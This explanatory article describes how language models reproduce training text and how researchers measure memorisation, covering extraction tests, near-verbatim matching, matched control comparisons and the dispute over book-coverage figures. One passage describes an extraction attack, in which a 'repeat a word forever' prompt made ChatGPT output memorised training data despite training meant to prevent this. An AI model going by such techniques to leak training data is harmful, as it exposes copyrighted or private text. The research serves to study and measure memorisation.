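# How Language Models Reproduce and Blend Their Cultural Sources

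## How a language model learns from text and produces it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can use those probabilities to write. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of existing writing called the training corpus, which includes web pages, books, news, encyclopaedia articles, academic papers, computer code and online conversation. Their output carries traces of this material. A model may repeat a paragraph of a novel word for word, or imitate the novelist's style in new sentences. It may also describe a "normal" breakfast that would be unfamiliar in much of the world. All of these traces come from a single procedure, which predicts one small piece of text at a time.

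### Tokens and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name is split into several, and 50 tokens make up roughly 37 English words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" as more likely than "chair" or "moon". The model adds one token to the text, then repeats the calculation using the longer text.

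The idea is older than today's models, and a simple program can illustrate it. The program in *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (2015) predicts each character from the few before it, using frequencies from Dickens's prose. With one character of context, it produces strings such as "Tenon thempea co ts". With three, it produces "Ther highly to a vice of eart", which is nonsense but mostly made of English words. The paper notes that some of the output looks almost archaic, with words like "yon" and "waite". Part of that is surely accident, but letter frequencies alone seem to preserve something of a text's period, even when the program copies hardly any phrases.

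A modern model computes probabilities from its weights, often many billions of numbers, rather than from a table of frequencies. During training, the developer's software runs the corpus through the model and compares each prediction with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The adjustment favours anything that improves prediction, including spelling, the capital of France, the cadence of a sermon and the colour of a bride's dress. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build the models mostly do not know where any of this is in the weights. Researchers therefore study what a model has learned chiefly through its outputs and the probabilities it assigns.

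The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication. For a passage of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that follows a prompt c:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which each token has a 90% probability. The whole passage then has a probability of about 0.5%. At 100 tokens, the probability falls to 0.0027%. If each of the 50 tokens had a 50% probability, the model would produce the passage less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

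A long passage can therefore have an appreciable probability only if the model gives the next token a probability close to 1 at nearly every step. Cooper and colleagues found a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* to which one version of Llama 1, a model from Meta, gave a probability of about 35%. Someone who prompted the model with the preceding words would need about three attempts, on average, to get the quotation verbatim. A probability this high may mean that the model has memorised the passage, or only that the passage is easy to guess, as a list of the months is.

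A researcher can obtain these figures by running the passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token, without generating text thousands of times. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which is one reason so much of the research uses open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A rule called the decoding procedure uses the probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small differences between computers. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and decoded greedily. The top token had a very high probability at each step, and the output was the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

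Sampling picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. After "Harry" the model will usually continue with "Potter", and occasionally with "Truman". Developers often restrict the choice. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens; Cooper and colleagues used k = 40. A setting called temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens when it is low and toward less likely ones when it is high.

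The choice of decoding rule matters for any claim about what a model reproduces. Under sampling, how often a model produces a certain passage is more informative than whether it can. Greedy decoding exaggerates the most likely option. If a model gives tea a 60% probability and coffee 40% as the drink in a breakfast scene, sampling produces tea in about six scenes out of ten, while greedy decoding produces it in all of them. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, argues more generally that models tend to overrepresent patterns that already dominate the training data because they favour high-probability outputs.

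### Pretraining and post-training

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, has released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family along with the finished models, as described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and finally on long documents, after which it could handle about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write five more questions, as on an exam paper.

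Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages. Many developers also pay people to rate answers. Those ratings bring the raters' own norms into the model, and San Martín describes these norms as often North American.

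The training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the data used to train Olmo 3 before post-training began. Even in a base model, therefore, part of the style may come from text that developers selected or produced to shape it.

Post-training also changes what a test for memorised text can reveal. A base model given the first half of a paragraph will continue it, while an assistant may summarise the book, comment on the quotation or decline. Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue text, because their method suits those better than chatbots. A commercial product may also filter its output, so that a passage the model has memorised never reaches the user, as Lemley and Cooper point out. It may also search the web and quote a page that was never in the training corpus.

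### Where the text comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed exactly what text they used to train ChatGPT and Claude, but San Martín cites evidence that the largest part comes from Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2007 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl (2026) counted 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts in its April 2026 release alone.

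Three other collections recur in research on cultural reproduction. Books3 is a pirated set of nearly 200,000 books that several models learned from, and it has become a focus of copyright litigation. Dolma is an openly published corpus for pretraining research. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for mixing training data, lists it at three trillion tokens. CulturaX is a cleaned collection of web text in 167 languages, sorted by language, not culture.

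Developers rarely use all of such material. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia came from a version of Dolma. The web pages came from another collection, from which an automatic classifier had kept only the 10% it scored highest for quality. Someone's judgment of good writing therefore helps determine which text the model is trained on.

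English is by far the most common language in the raw material. According to San Martín, it accounted for 42.08% of the content in Common Crawl's November 2025 release, followed by Russian at 6.48%. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English made up 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 release. This small drop could come from a change in what the crawler visits as easily as from a change in the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, lists the shares of 30 languages, not including Russian, in the March 2026 release. The list shows that a language's presence online only loosely follows its number of speakers.

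| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages, March 2026 (%) | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| French | 4.61 | 310 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 |
| Fijian | 0.0001 | 0.35 |

German has about nine times as many pages as Arabic, with little more than a third of the speakers. These figures count pages, not words, and depend on software that identifies each page's main language. *M-GATE* warns that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. But the imbalance is not in dispute. Common Crawl refers to the "overrepresentation of English-language content" and has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses since December 2024. Collections that cover more languages still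 have this problem. FineWeb-2, another corpus built from Common Crawl, covers 1,915 languages, but *DCAD-2000* (2025) places 1,794 of them in its lowest category of available text.

Language is only a rough guide to culture. A page in English may come from Lagos or Mumbai, and a page in Spanish from any of about twenty countries. San Martín cites an estimate that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the content in one filtered version of Common Crawl, with India second at 3.4%, though the servers may be in different countries from the writers.

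A growing share of web pages contain text that AI has generated or edited. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest release contained such text, up from almost none before 2022. Programs that detect AI text raise false alarms and miss cases, so the team corrected for both errors, measuring the first on pages from before 2022 and the second on labelled examples. The share ranged from 11.6% on the web's most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. These estimates don't show how much of the text passes developers' quality filters. But newer models evidently learn in part from the output of older ones, and a phrase that a 2026 model produces may have passed through several models since a person last wrote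 it.

### Cultural sources and the Dickens example

A cultural source is anything people have made or share that text can convey. The term covers individual works, such as a novel or a song, as well as an author's style, a stock plot such as the stranger who comes to town, and the customs and values of a society. A work is comparatively easy to recognise in an output because it has definite wording, whereas a custom has no set wording and is spread across millions of documents. Customs also often go unstated, because writers seldom explain what their readers already know.

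A language model given the words "It was the best of times", which open Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, may continue with "it was the worst of times", as the novel does. We can check the match against the book, and we can multiply the token probabilities to measure how strongly the model favours that continuation. Neither method shows where the model learned the line, because it also appears on quotation sites, in school essays and in many headlines. A sentence from the middle of a late chapter would be a far better test of whether the model had memorised the novel.

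The model may instead write a pastiche of Dickens, with long balanced clauses and a moral aside, in which no sentence is his. A search for matching words will then find almost nothing, so the test has to measure style, using either readers or software that attributes texts to authors. A model doesn't need to have seen a particular passage to imitate its style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) trained a small model only on books from 1880 to 1914 and asked it to continue passages from books left out of its training data. The small model wrote less coherently than GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI, but was much better than a present-day model at reproducing the style of the period.

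The continuation may instead have nothing to do with Dickens. For example, a young woman may return to her home town after ten years away, and rain begins to fall. One such opening is not suspicious, since many people might have written it. A pattern becomes visible only when we compare many outputs, using openings by human writers as the baseline. If the woman and the rain appear in thirty continuations out of a hundred, and in those of other companies' models too, the model is reproducing a stock opening.

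Finally, the scene may be written as if for an English reader. The characters put the kettle on, complain about the trains and plan a fortnight by the sea, all without explanation. This can happen even when the style is plain and no phrase comes from a particular book. To detect the assumption, a researcher has to vary the request, for instance by asking in Hindi or specifying a reader in Lagos, and compare the results with what such readers find familiar.

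The same model can produce all four continuations in four successive runs, because each run samples from the same probabilities. A single text can also combine them. For example, a pastiche of Dickens may copy a clause from the novel and assume throughout that the reader is English, but a test for copied wording would detect only the clause.

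## How to tell a memorised text from a predictable one

When a model's output matches a training text, the match alone does not show whether the model memorised the words or could have predicted them. Most passages are more predictable than a paragraph from the middle of a novel but less predictable than a list of the months.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

The most common definitions separate what a model has memorised from what it outputs. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training text as memorised if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that text. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model's weights. Regurgitation happens later, when the model outputs a near-exact copy of training text, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction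 is regurgitation that a user deliberately brings about.

In an example from The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, GPT-4 continued the opening of a Times article with hundreds of words of the original, changing only a few. If the newspaper's staff wrote the prompt to obtain the article, this was extraction. If a student had pasted in the same opening and asked for help with an essay, the same output would have been regurgitation without extraction. In both cases, the model had memorised the article before it was prompted. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that regurgitation implies memorisation, because the text can only have come from the model, unless the product was searching the web.

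A model may have memorised a text but never output it, because a filter blocks it or nobody has found the right prompt. Google Books is a rough parallel. Google holds complete scans of the books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its snippet view.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by pointing out that a toothpick also "contains" the day's lead article, given a precise enough scheme for measuring the toothpick and translating the result into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer with an imaginary model that only outputs its own prompt. That model can produce any article, but it has learned nothing because the user has to supply every word. Likewise, whoever devises the toothpick scheme has to supply the article. GPT-4 added sentences from the article that were not in the prompt, so that information came from the model. A sound test for memorisation must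 therefore exclude words that the prompt supplied.

These definitions also don't count mere resemblance as memorisation. When a user asked an OpenAI image generator for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, it drew a recognisable Vader, though no such picture existed for it to copy. The model had combined things it had learned separately. The resemblance may still matter in law.

### The 50-token test

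In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and decodes greedily for 50 more. If the output matches the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 words, which *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes as the field's minimum length. The conversion varies with the text. In the training data of an older model, GPT-Neo, 50 tokens averaged only 25 words, which is still longer than a typical English sentence. Length matters because each extra word is another chance for two texts to differ, so unrelated writers often produce the same five words but almost never the same 37.

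Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage's exact ending. Probabilistic extraction measures the probability that the model would produce that ending in one attempt. Researchers often count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.001 under top-k sampling with k = 40.

An ending with a probability of 0.9 per token, and so about 0.005 overall, is above the cut-off. If p is the probability of success in one attempt and δ is the risk of failure we are willing to accept, the number of attempts needed to see the ending at least once is:

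n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance of success, δ is 0.01 and n is about 890, which anyone with access to the model could manage. If each token instead has a probability of 0.3, the ending has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. At a thousand attempts a second, a 99% chance of seeing it would take more than a million times the age of the universe. Still, 0.3 is high for one particular token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Fifty such tokens in a row may be far more probable than a similar passage the model has never seen. That would be a sign of memorisation, even though nobody could ever sample the text.

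Exact matching misses cases that readers would call copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's wording, so the standard test did not count the passage as extracted. But the exact wording had a probability of 0.1431, so it would appear in about one attempt in seven. The greedy version had a probability of 0.1477, and a third near-identical version had 0.0671. Together, these give the model at least a 0.3579 probability of producing the passage in a recognisable form.

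"Nearly identical" needs a measure. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two token sequences differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a model adds one stray word at the start of a 50-token ending and then copies the rest exactly, every later token is shifted and the Hamming distance may be close to 50. If the stray word is a single token, the Levenshtein distance is only 2, with one edit for the added token and one for the token it pushes off the end. A typical tolerance is five edits.

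The near-verbatim probability is hard to calculate because so many endings qualify. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion endings differ from a given one in two places or fewer. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step (20 works well). They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. This sum is a minimum for the true probability, since the search may miss some versions. With OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages counted as extracted under exact matching and 2.57% under near-verbatim matching. Some passages had an exact probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 0.85. This can happen under top-k sampling when a single token of the original, perhaps a punctuation mark, falls outside the 40 most probable.

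### Matches that prove little

A high rate of exact copying is not evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT lines from the opening of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and a parody they had just invented, and it repeated both equally well. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment. By copying from the prompt, the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries that appeared after its training.

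A subtler test has the same weakness. A method published in 2024 searches by computer for a prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model output a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the method treats the sentence as memorised, because the model must have supplied the rest. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passes this test with Llama 2 13B, since a 14-token prompt brings out the 17 tokens of the quotation. Cooper and colleagues then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about being allowed to imagine the worst but then having to act. The model was trained long before the remark and could not have memorised it, yet the remark also passes, because a 22-token prompt brought out its 23 tokens.

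The comparison is imperfect. The team had changed the method's condition for success from an exact match at every token to a high average probability per token. The Brunson prompt also contained several words of the remark itself, while the Gretzky prompt contained none of the quotation. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, which is on many posters. But if the method can also succeed on a remark the model has never seen, its success on the Gretzky line isn't evidence of memorisation.

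Researchers disagree about whether short matching phrases show memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models further trained on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That figure counts every run of five or more words, across 100 outputs for each excerpt, that appeared anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that a run such as "two cups on the table" could turn up in any kitchen scene. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam, the night and a marsh, and the model produces eight consecutive words of the original just by turning the summary into prose.

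For 24 of the paper's 243 book–model pairs, this measure gave coverage of 20–51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The paper also found some unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. The paper did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, so the extent to which the coverage figures overstate memorisation is unknown.

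Even longer matches can be mistaken for memorisation if the text is regular enough. The Stanford AI Lab describes a case with Pythia 6.9B, an open research model with saved versions from different points in its training. Given the start of a list of medical abbreviations, the model continued with the exact wording of a sequence that occurs only once in its corpus. A version saved before training reached that sequence gave the same continuation, so the model didn't need that single exposure to produce it. Presumably it had seen the abbreviations elsewhere and could follow the format of the list.

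Memory and prediction can also combine within one sentence. Most models of about seven billion parameters can complete the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab altered a model's internal calculations at each word of the prompt to see which later words changed. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" before it. A model may therefore store only the surprising choices in a passage and predict the rest from general knowledge of English. If so, the evidence of memory lies in a few tokens, and a short ending may contain none of them.

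### Text that was never in the corpus

The most direct way to test whether a model's wording comes from a particular text is to train the model again without that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The team deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

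The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The team then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence. This discarded about 31% of the corpus, but a model trained on the remainder still completed about 1% of the sequences.

Many of the sequences that survived the exact deletion were templates, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname in each copy, or a page giving the phase of the moon on a certain date. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the selection step with a different model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that many of the texts it completed were software licences and other boilerplate. The sequences that survived the harsher filter were mostly patterns that a model could work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues searched the original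 corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found a near-duplicate of each one. They saw no case of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model produces distinctive wording that it could neither piece together from similar texts nor continue from an obvious pattern.

In a second experiment, the team showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a news article and a tweet, and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After brief further training on the damaged copies of the tweet, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original text, though no copy contained a long unbroken piece of it.

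Cooper and colleagues disagree with readers who take these results to mean that verbatim output is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that the deleted texts were not really absent from the training data, because close variants remained. In their view, a model that has read a thousand copies of a paragraph with different surnames is relying on memory when it completes the paragraph with a new surname. They therefore count a text as part of the training data if anything sufficiently close to it was there.

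The reply deals well with the templates, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of the surviving sequences as belonging to the training data under a looser definition. It deals less well with the Roman numerals, which are simply predictable. The experiments also used endings of 25 tokens, half the usual length, and shorter endings are easier to predict. A narrower warning still holds. A verbatim completion is good evidence that a model has seen the text in some form, but it does not show that a specific document was in the corpus, and deleting that document may not stop the model from producing its words.

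### The matched comparison

Retraining a large model for every disputed text would cost far too much. The matched comparison of Cooper and colleagues keeps the model as it is and changes the text. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the passages to test, known as candidates, which are in the training data or may be.
2. The researcher collects controls: passages of the same kind, format and length that the model cannot have seen. For older Wikipedia entries, the controls might come from entries written after the model's training.
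3. Every passage goes through the same procedure, with the same length of prompt and the same decoding rule. Each receives a score, usually the probability of its ending.
4. The researcher ranks each candidate's score among those of the controls and counts the candidate as memorised only if it comes close enough to the top.

The ranking gives a number called the conformal p-value. With N controls, it is:

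p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A small value means that hardly any unseen passages score as high as the candidate. The researcher sets the false-positive rate in advance, which is how often the test may label an unseen passage as memorised. K is that rate multiplied by N + 1, rounded down, and the test labels the candidate as memorised if it scores above the K-th highest control score.

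With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 10, so the candidate must score higher than the tenth-highest control. If nine controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%, and it passes. If it ties with the tenth, ten controls score at least as high, so its p-value is 11/1,000, or 1.1%, and it fails.

The guarantee holds because an unseen candidate, picked in the same way as the 999 controls, is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 1%. Statisticians call the candidate and controls exchangeable in this case, and the result holds however the scores are distributed. The researcher does need enough controls, because with only 50 the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or nearly 2%, and no candidate could pass at the 1% level.

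The same procedure handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. The controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate passes.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data, dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the model decoded greedily.

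| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive rate, from the controls | False positives as a share of apparent extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

A study that tested only the training passages with 10-token endings would attribute the whole 7.54% to memorisation. About 24% of those apparent extractions are false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. The problem almost disappears with 50-token endings. The 0.04% comes from a single control passage that the model reproduced, and that passage turned out to contain text from before the cut-off, so even 5% is too high.

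Using probabilities instead of greedy decoding makes the contrast sharper. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needs a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token ending needs only about 0.000009. After subtracting the expected false positives, the team counted 1.06% of the 10-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorised. The shorter endings produced many more matches but much less evidence of memorisation. A fixed cut-off such as 0.001 is therefore over a hundred times stricter than necessary for the longer endings here and far too lenient for the shorter ones.

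Testing a single book requires a different version of the method, because there is no larger population to sample from. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in the Books3 collection with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1 was trained. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was the 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first had to remove quotations from older works, since *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. They then scored overlapping 50-token endings throughout both books in each pair and used the highest score in the newer one as the threshold.

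For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which correspond to average probabilities of roughly 0.29 and 0.38 per token. The imaginary passage above, with 0.3 per token, would therefore count as memorised under the lowest threshold but not under the highest. Each threshold is only the highest score that one control book reached, and it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate. However, in the three books with substantial memorisation, most of the text that passed the threshold still passed after the team raised it 100,000-fold.

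No one could obtain most of this text by sampling. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter meaning for "extractable memorisation". The passage must pass the matched comparison, and a user must also be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text counts as memorised, but only 12.3% counts as extractable word for word.

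The results depend on the controls, which should be texts the model hasn't seen. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a test of the existing ones has to use other detective fiction or general prose as controls. If that prose is harder to predict than a new Holmes story would be, the threshold will be too low and the test will count too many passages as memorised. If the model has already seen the controls, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorised passages. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a text is new to the model. Twelve of the 5,000 supposedly new Wikipedia passages turned out to contain older text, and removing them raised the estimated rate of memorisation at the strictest threshold from 0.44% to 3.06%.

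The false-positive rate is also an average across passages. A researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about 50 to be wrongly flagged as memorised. These will probably include disproportionately many lists, templates and other patterned texts, so a surprising result for one such passage is worth checking again.

### What a failed test leaves open

A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised, because another way of prompting and scoring might bring the text out clearly enough to pass. The controls limit how often the researcher wrongly finds memorisation, but not how often the researcher misses it.

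Cooper and Grimmelmann describe a case in which the usual tests missed a large amount of memorised text. OpenAI had said that it trained its ChatGPT models to avoid reproducing such text, and prompts that gave the start of a passage mostly failed to extract any. In late 2023, a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem" or "book", forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black. The team recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200. ChatGPT had memorised all of them before anyone thought of the prompt, so a tester who had tried only the usual methods a month earlier would have had no grounds for saying that it hadn't.

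## Which books and other texts models have memorised

Researchers have usually measured memorisation as an average over passages picked at random from a model's training data. In the matched comparison, for instance, OLMo 2 32B reproduced fewer than 1% of the Wikipedia passages. An average like this is a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorised. A model that had memorised all of one book in a hundred would score the same as a model that had memorised one page in a hundred of every book, although only the first could reproduce a whole novel.

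### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books one at a time, all from the pirated collection Books3. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models.

For each book, the team's software runs the 50-token test on the first 100 tokens, then moves forward ten characters at a time, repeating the test until it reaches the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. Outsiders rarely know how a developer split books into pieces for training, so the team tried as many starting points as it could.

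A passage counts as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing its ending. This is the usual cut-off, and it requires a typical probability of about 87% for each token. Almost every character of the book's text falls within many of these endings, and the team assigns it the highest probability of any ending that contains it. This produces a map of the whole book that marks the memorised stretches and leaves the rest blank.

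By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The exceptions depended on the model as well as the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Every version of Llama 1 passed the cut-off for the same quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, but the version with 30 billion parameters was the most likely to produce it.

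The test has two limits. The researcher supplies 50 tokens of the real book before every ending, so a high score does not mean that someone without the book could get it from the model. The cut-off is also strict, as the matched comparison later showed, so it misses text that a model has memorised but would hardly ever output. "Most models do not memorise most books" is therefore a safer claim about what the models readily produce than about what their weights contain.

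For *Harry Potter*, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and generated the rest without random sampling, so the model's own output soon became the context for everything after it. This produced a nearly perfect copy of the book, which is about 300 pages long. The model made small errors, but they did not lead it into a different story.

Cooper reprints part of the last chapter and marks where the model's text differs from the Books3 text. In one line, Ginny Weasley calls her mother "Mum" in one text and "Mom" in the other. The British and American editions differ over words of this kind, so the model may have mixed two editions of the book.

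In January 2026, researchers reported that deployed commercial models can also output long stretches of copyrighted books, though the amount varies greatly between models.

### An early test with missing names

In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Kent Chang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 short passages of fiction with one character's name removed and asked them to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a correct answer suggested that the model had some memory of the book. The models did best on out-of-copyright classics and on popular science fiction and fantasy, and they were more accurate on books whose text appeared more often on the web.

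Supplying one name is much weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing 50 tokens. A model might get the name right because it was trained on summaries and fan sites, without having memorised any of the author's sentences. But the test needed no access to a model's probabilities, so it worked on commercial products. It gave researchers an early indication of which books these models could recognise.

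### The disputed figure of 85–90%

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of results for recent books. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 contemporary authors, ranging from Nobel laureates to E. L. James. They first trained each model a little further to turn summaries into prose, then gave it summaries of passages from books left out of this extra training. Any wording from these books in a model's output must therefore have come from its earlier training, the summary or chance.

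Coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within matches of at least five words, reached 85–90% for a few books. It averaged 48.5% for the 51 books by authors whose work was not in the extra training data, and 35.2% for the 30 books by authors whose other works were. Before the extra training, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and none of its matches was longer than 26 words.

Cooper published a critique of the paper in September 2026, after people preparing copyright lawsuits had begun asking about it. Cooper disputes whether coverage measures memorisation, but does not doubt that commercial models have memorised a great deal of copyrighted text, and considers it very plausible that further training could reveal large amounts of it.

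Five-word matches are much shorter than the usual 37 words. A five-word match may contain only four ordinary words, because the software splits words at apostrophes and so counts "don't" as two.

The number of attempts makes this worse. The team generated 100 outputs for every passage and compared each one with the entire book, not only with the passage in question. A book of 300 passages therefore gets 30,000 outputs, or about a hundred times its own length in text. Suppose that a stock phrase turns up by chance in one output in 10,000. The probability that it turns up at least once is:

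1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

One such match is enough, and if the phrase occurs six times in the book, the software marks all six places as covered.

Cooper's other main concern is the summaries, which are each about half as long as the passage and follow the same order of events. Liu and colleagues calculated that a summary contained on average 57% of the names in the passage and about 20% of its content words. They discounted any five-word run in the output that also appeared in the summary, but this does not catch wording that a model pieces together from scattered names and phrases, as in Cooper's Frodo example. According to Cooper, the team's published code also included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, but apparently no such instruction for the other two models.

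As a control, the team used machine-written stories for the extra training and then tested *The Handmaid's Tale*, rather than testing books published after the models' training. Coverage for GPT-4o was 19.4%, which the team described as close to no extraction. Cooper replies that the team cannot treat this figure as negligible in a control and also count it as a fifth of a book memorised in the main results.

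Before any extra training, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 6.3%, and its longest match was 18 words. After training on the machine-written stories, its coverage had tripled, but its longest match was still 18 words. So for this model and this book, coverage can rise a long way without any increase in the kind of copying that most readers would recognise. Under the same conditions, the other two models produced some longer matches, of 64 and 90 words.

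### Checks on the coverage figures

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains three other checks that bear on these objections. None of them settles the dispute over coverage.

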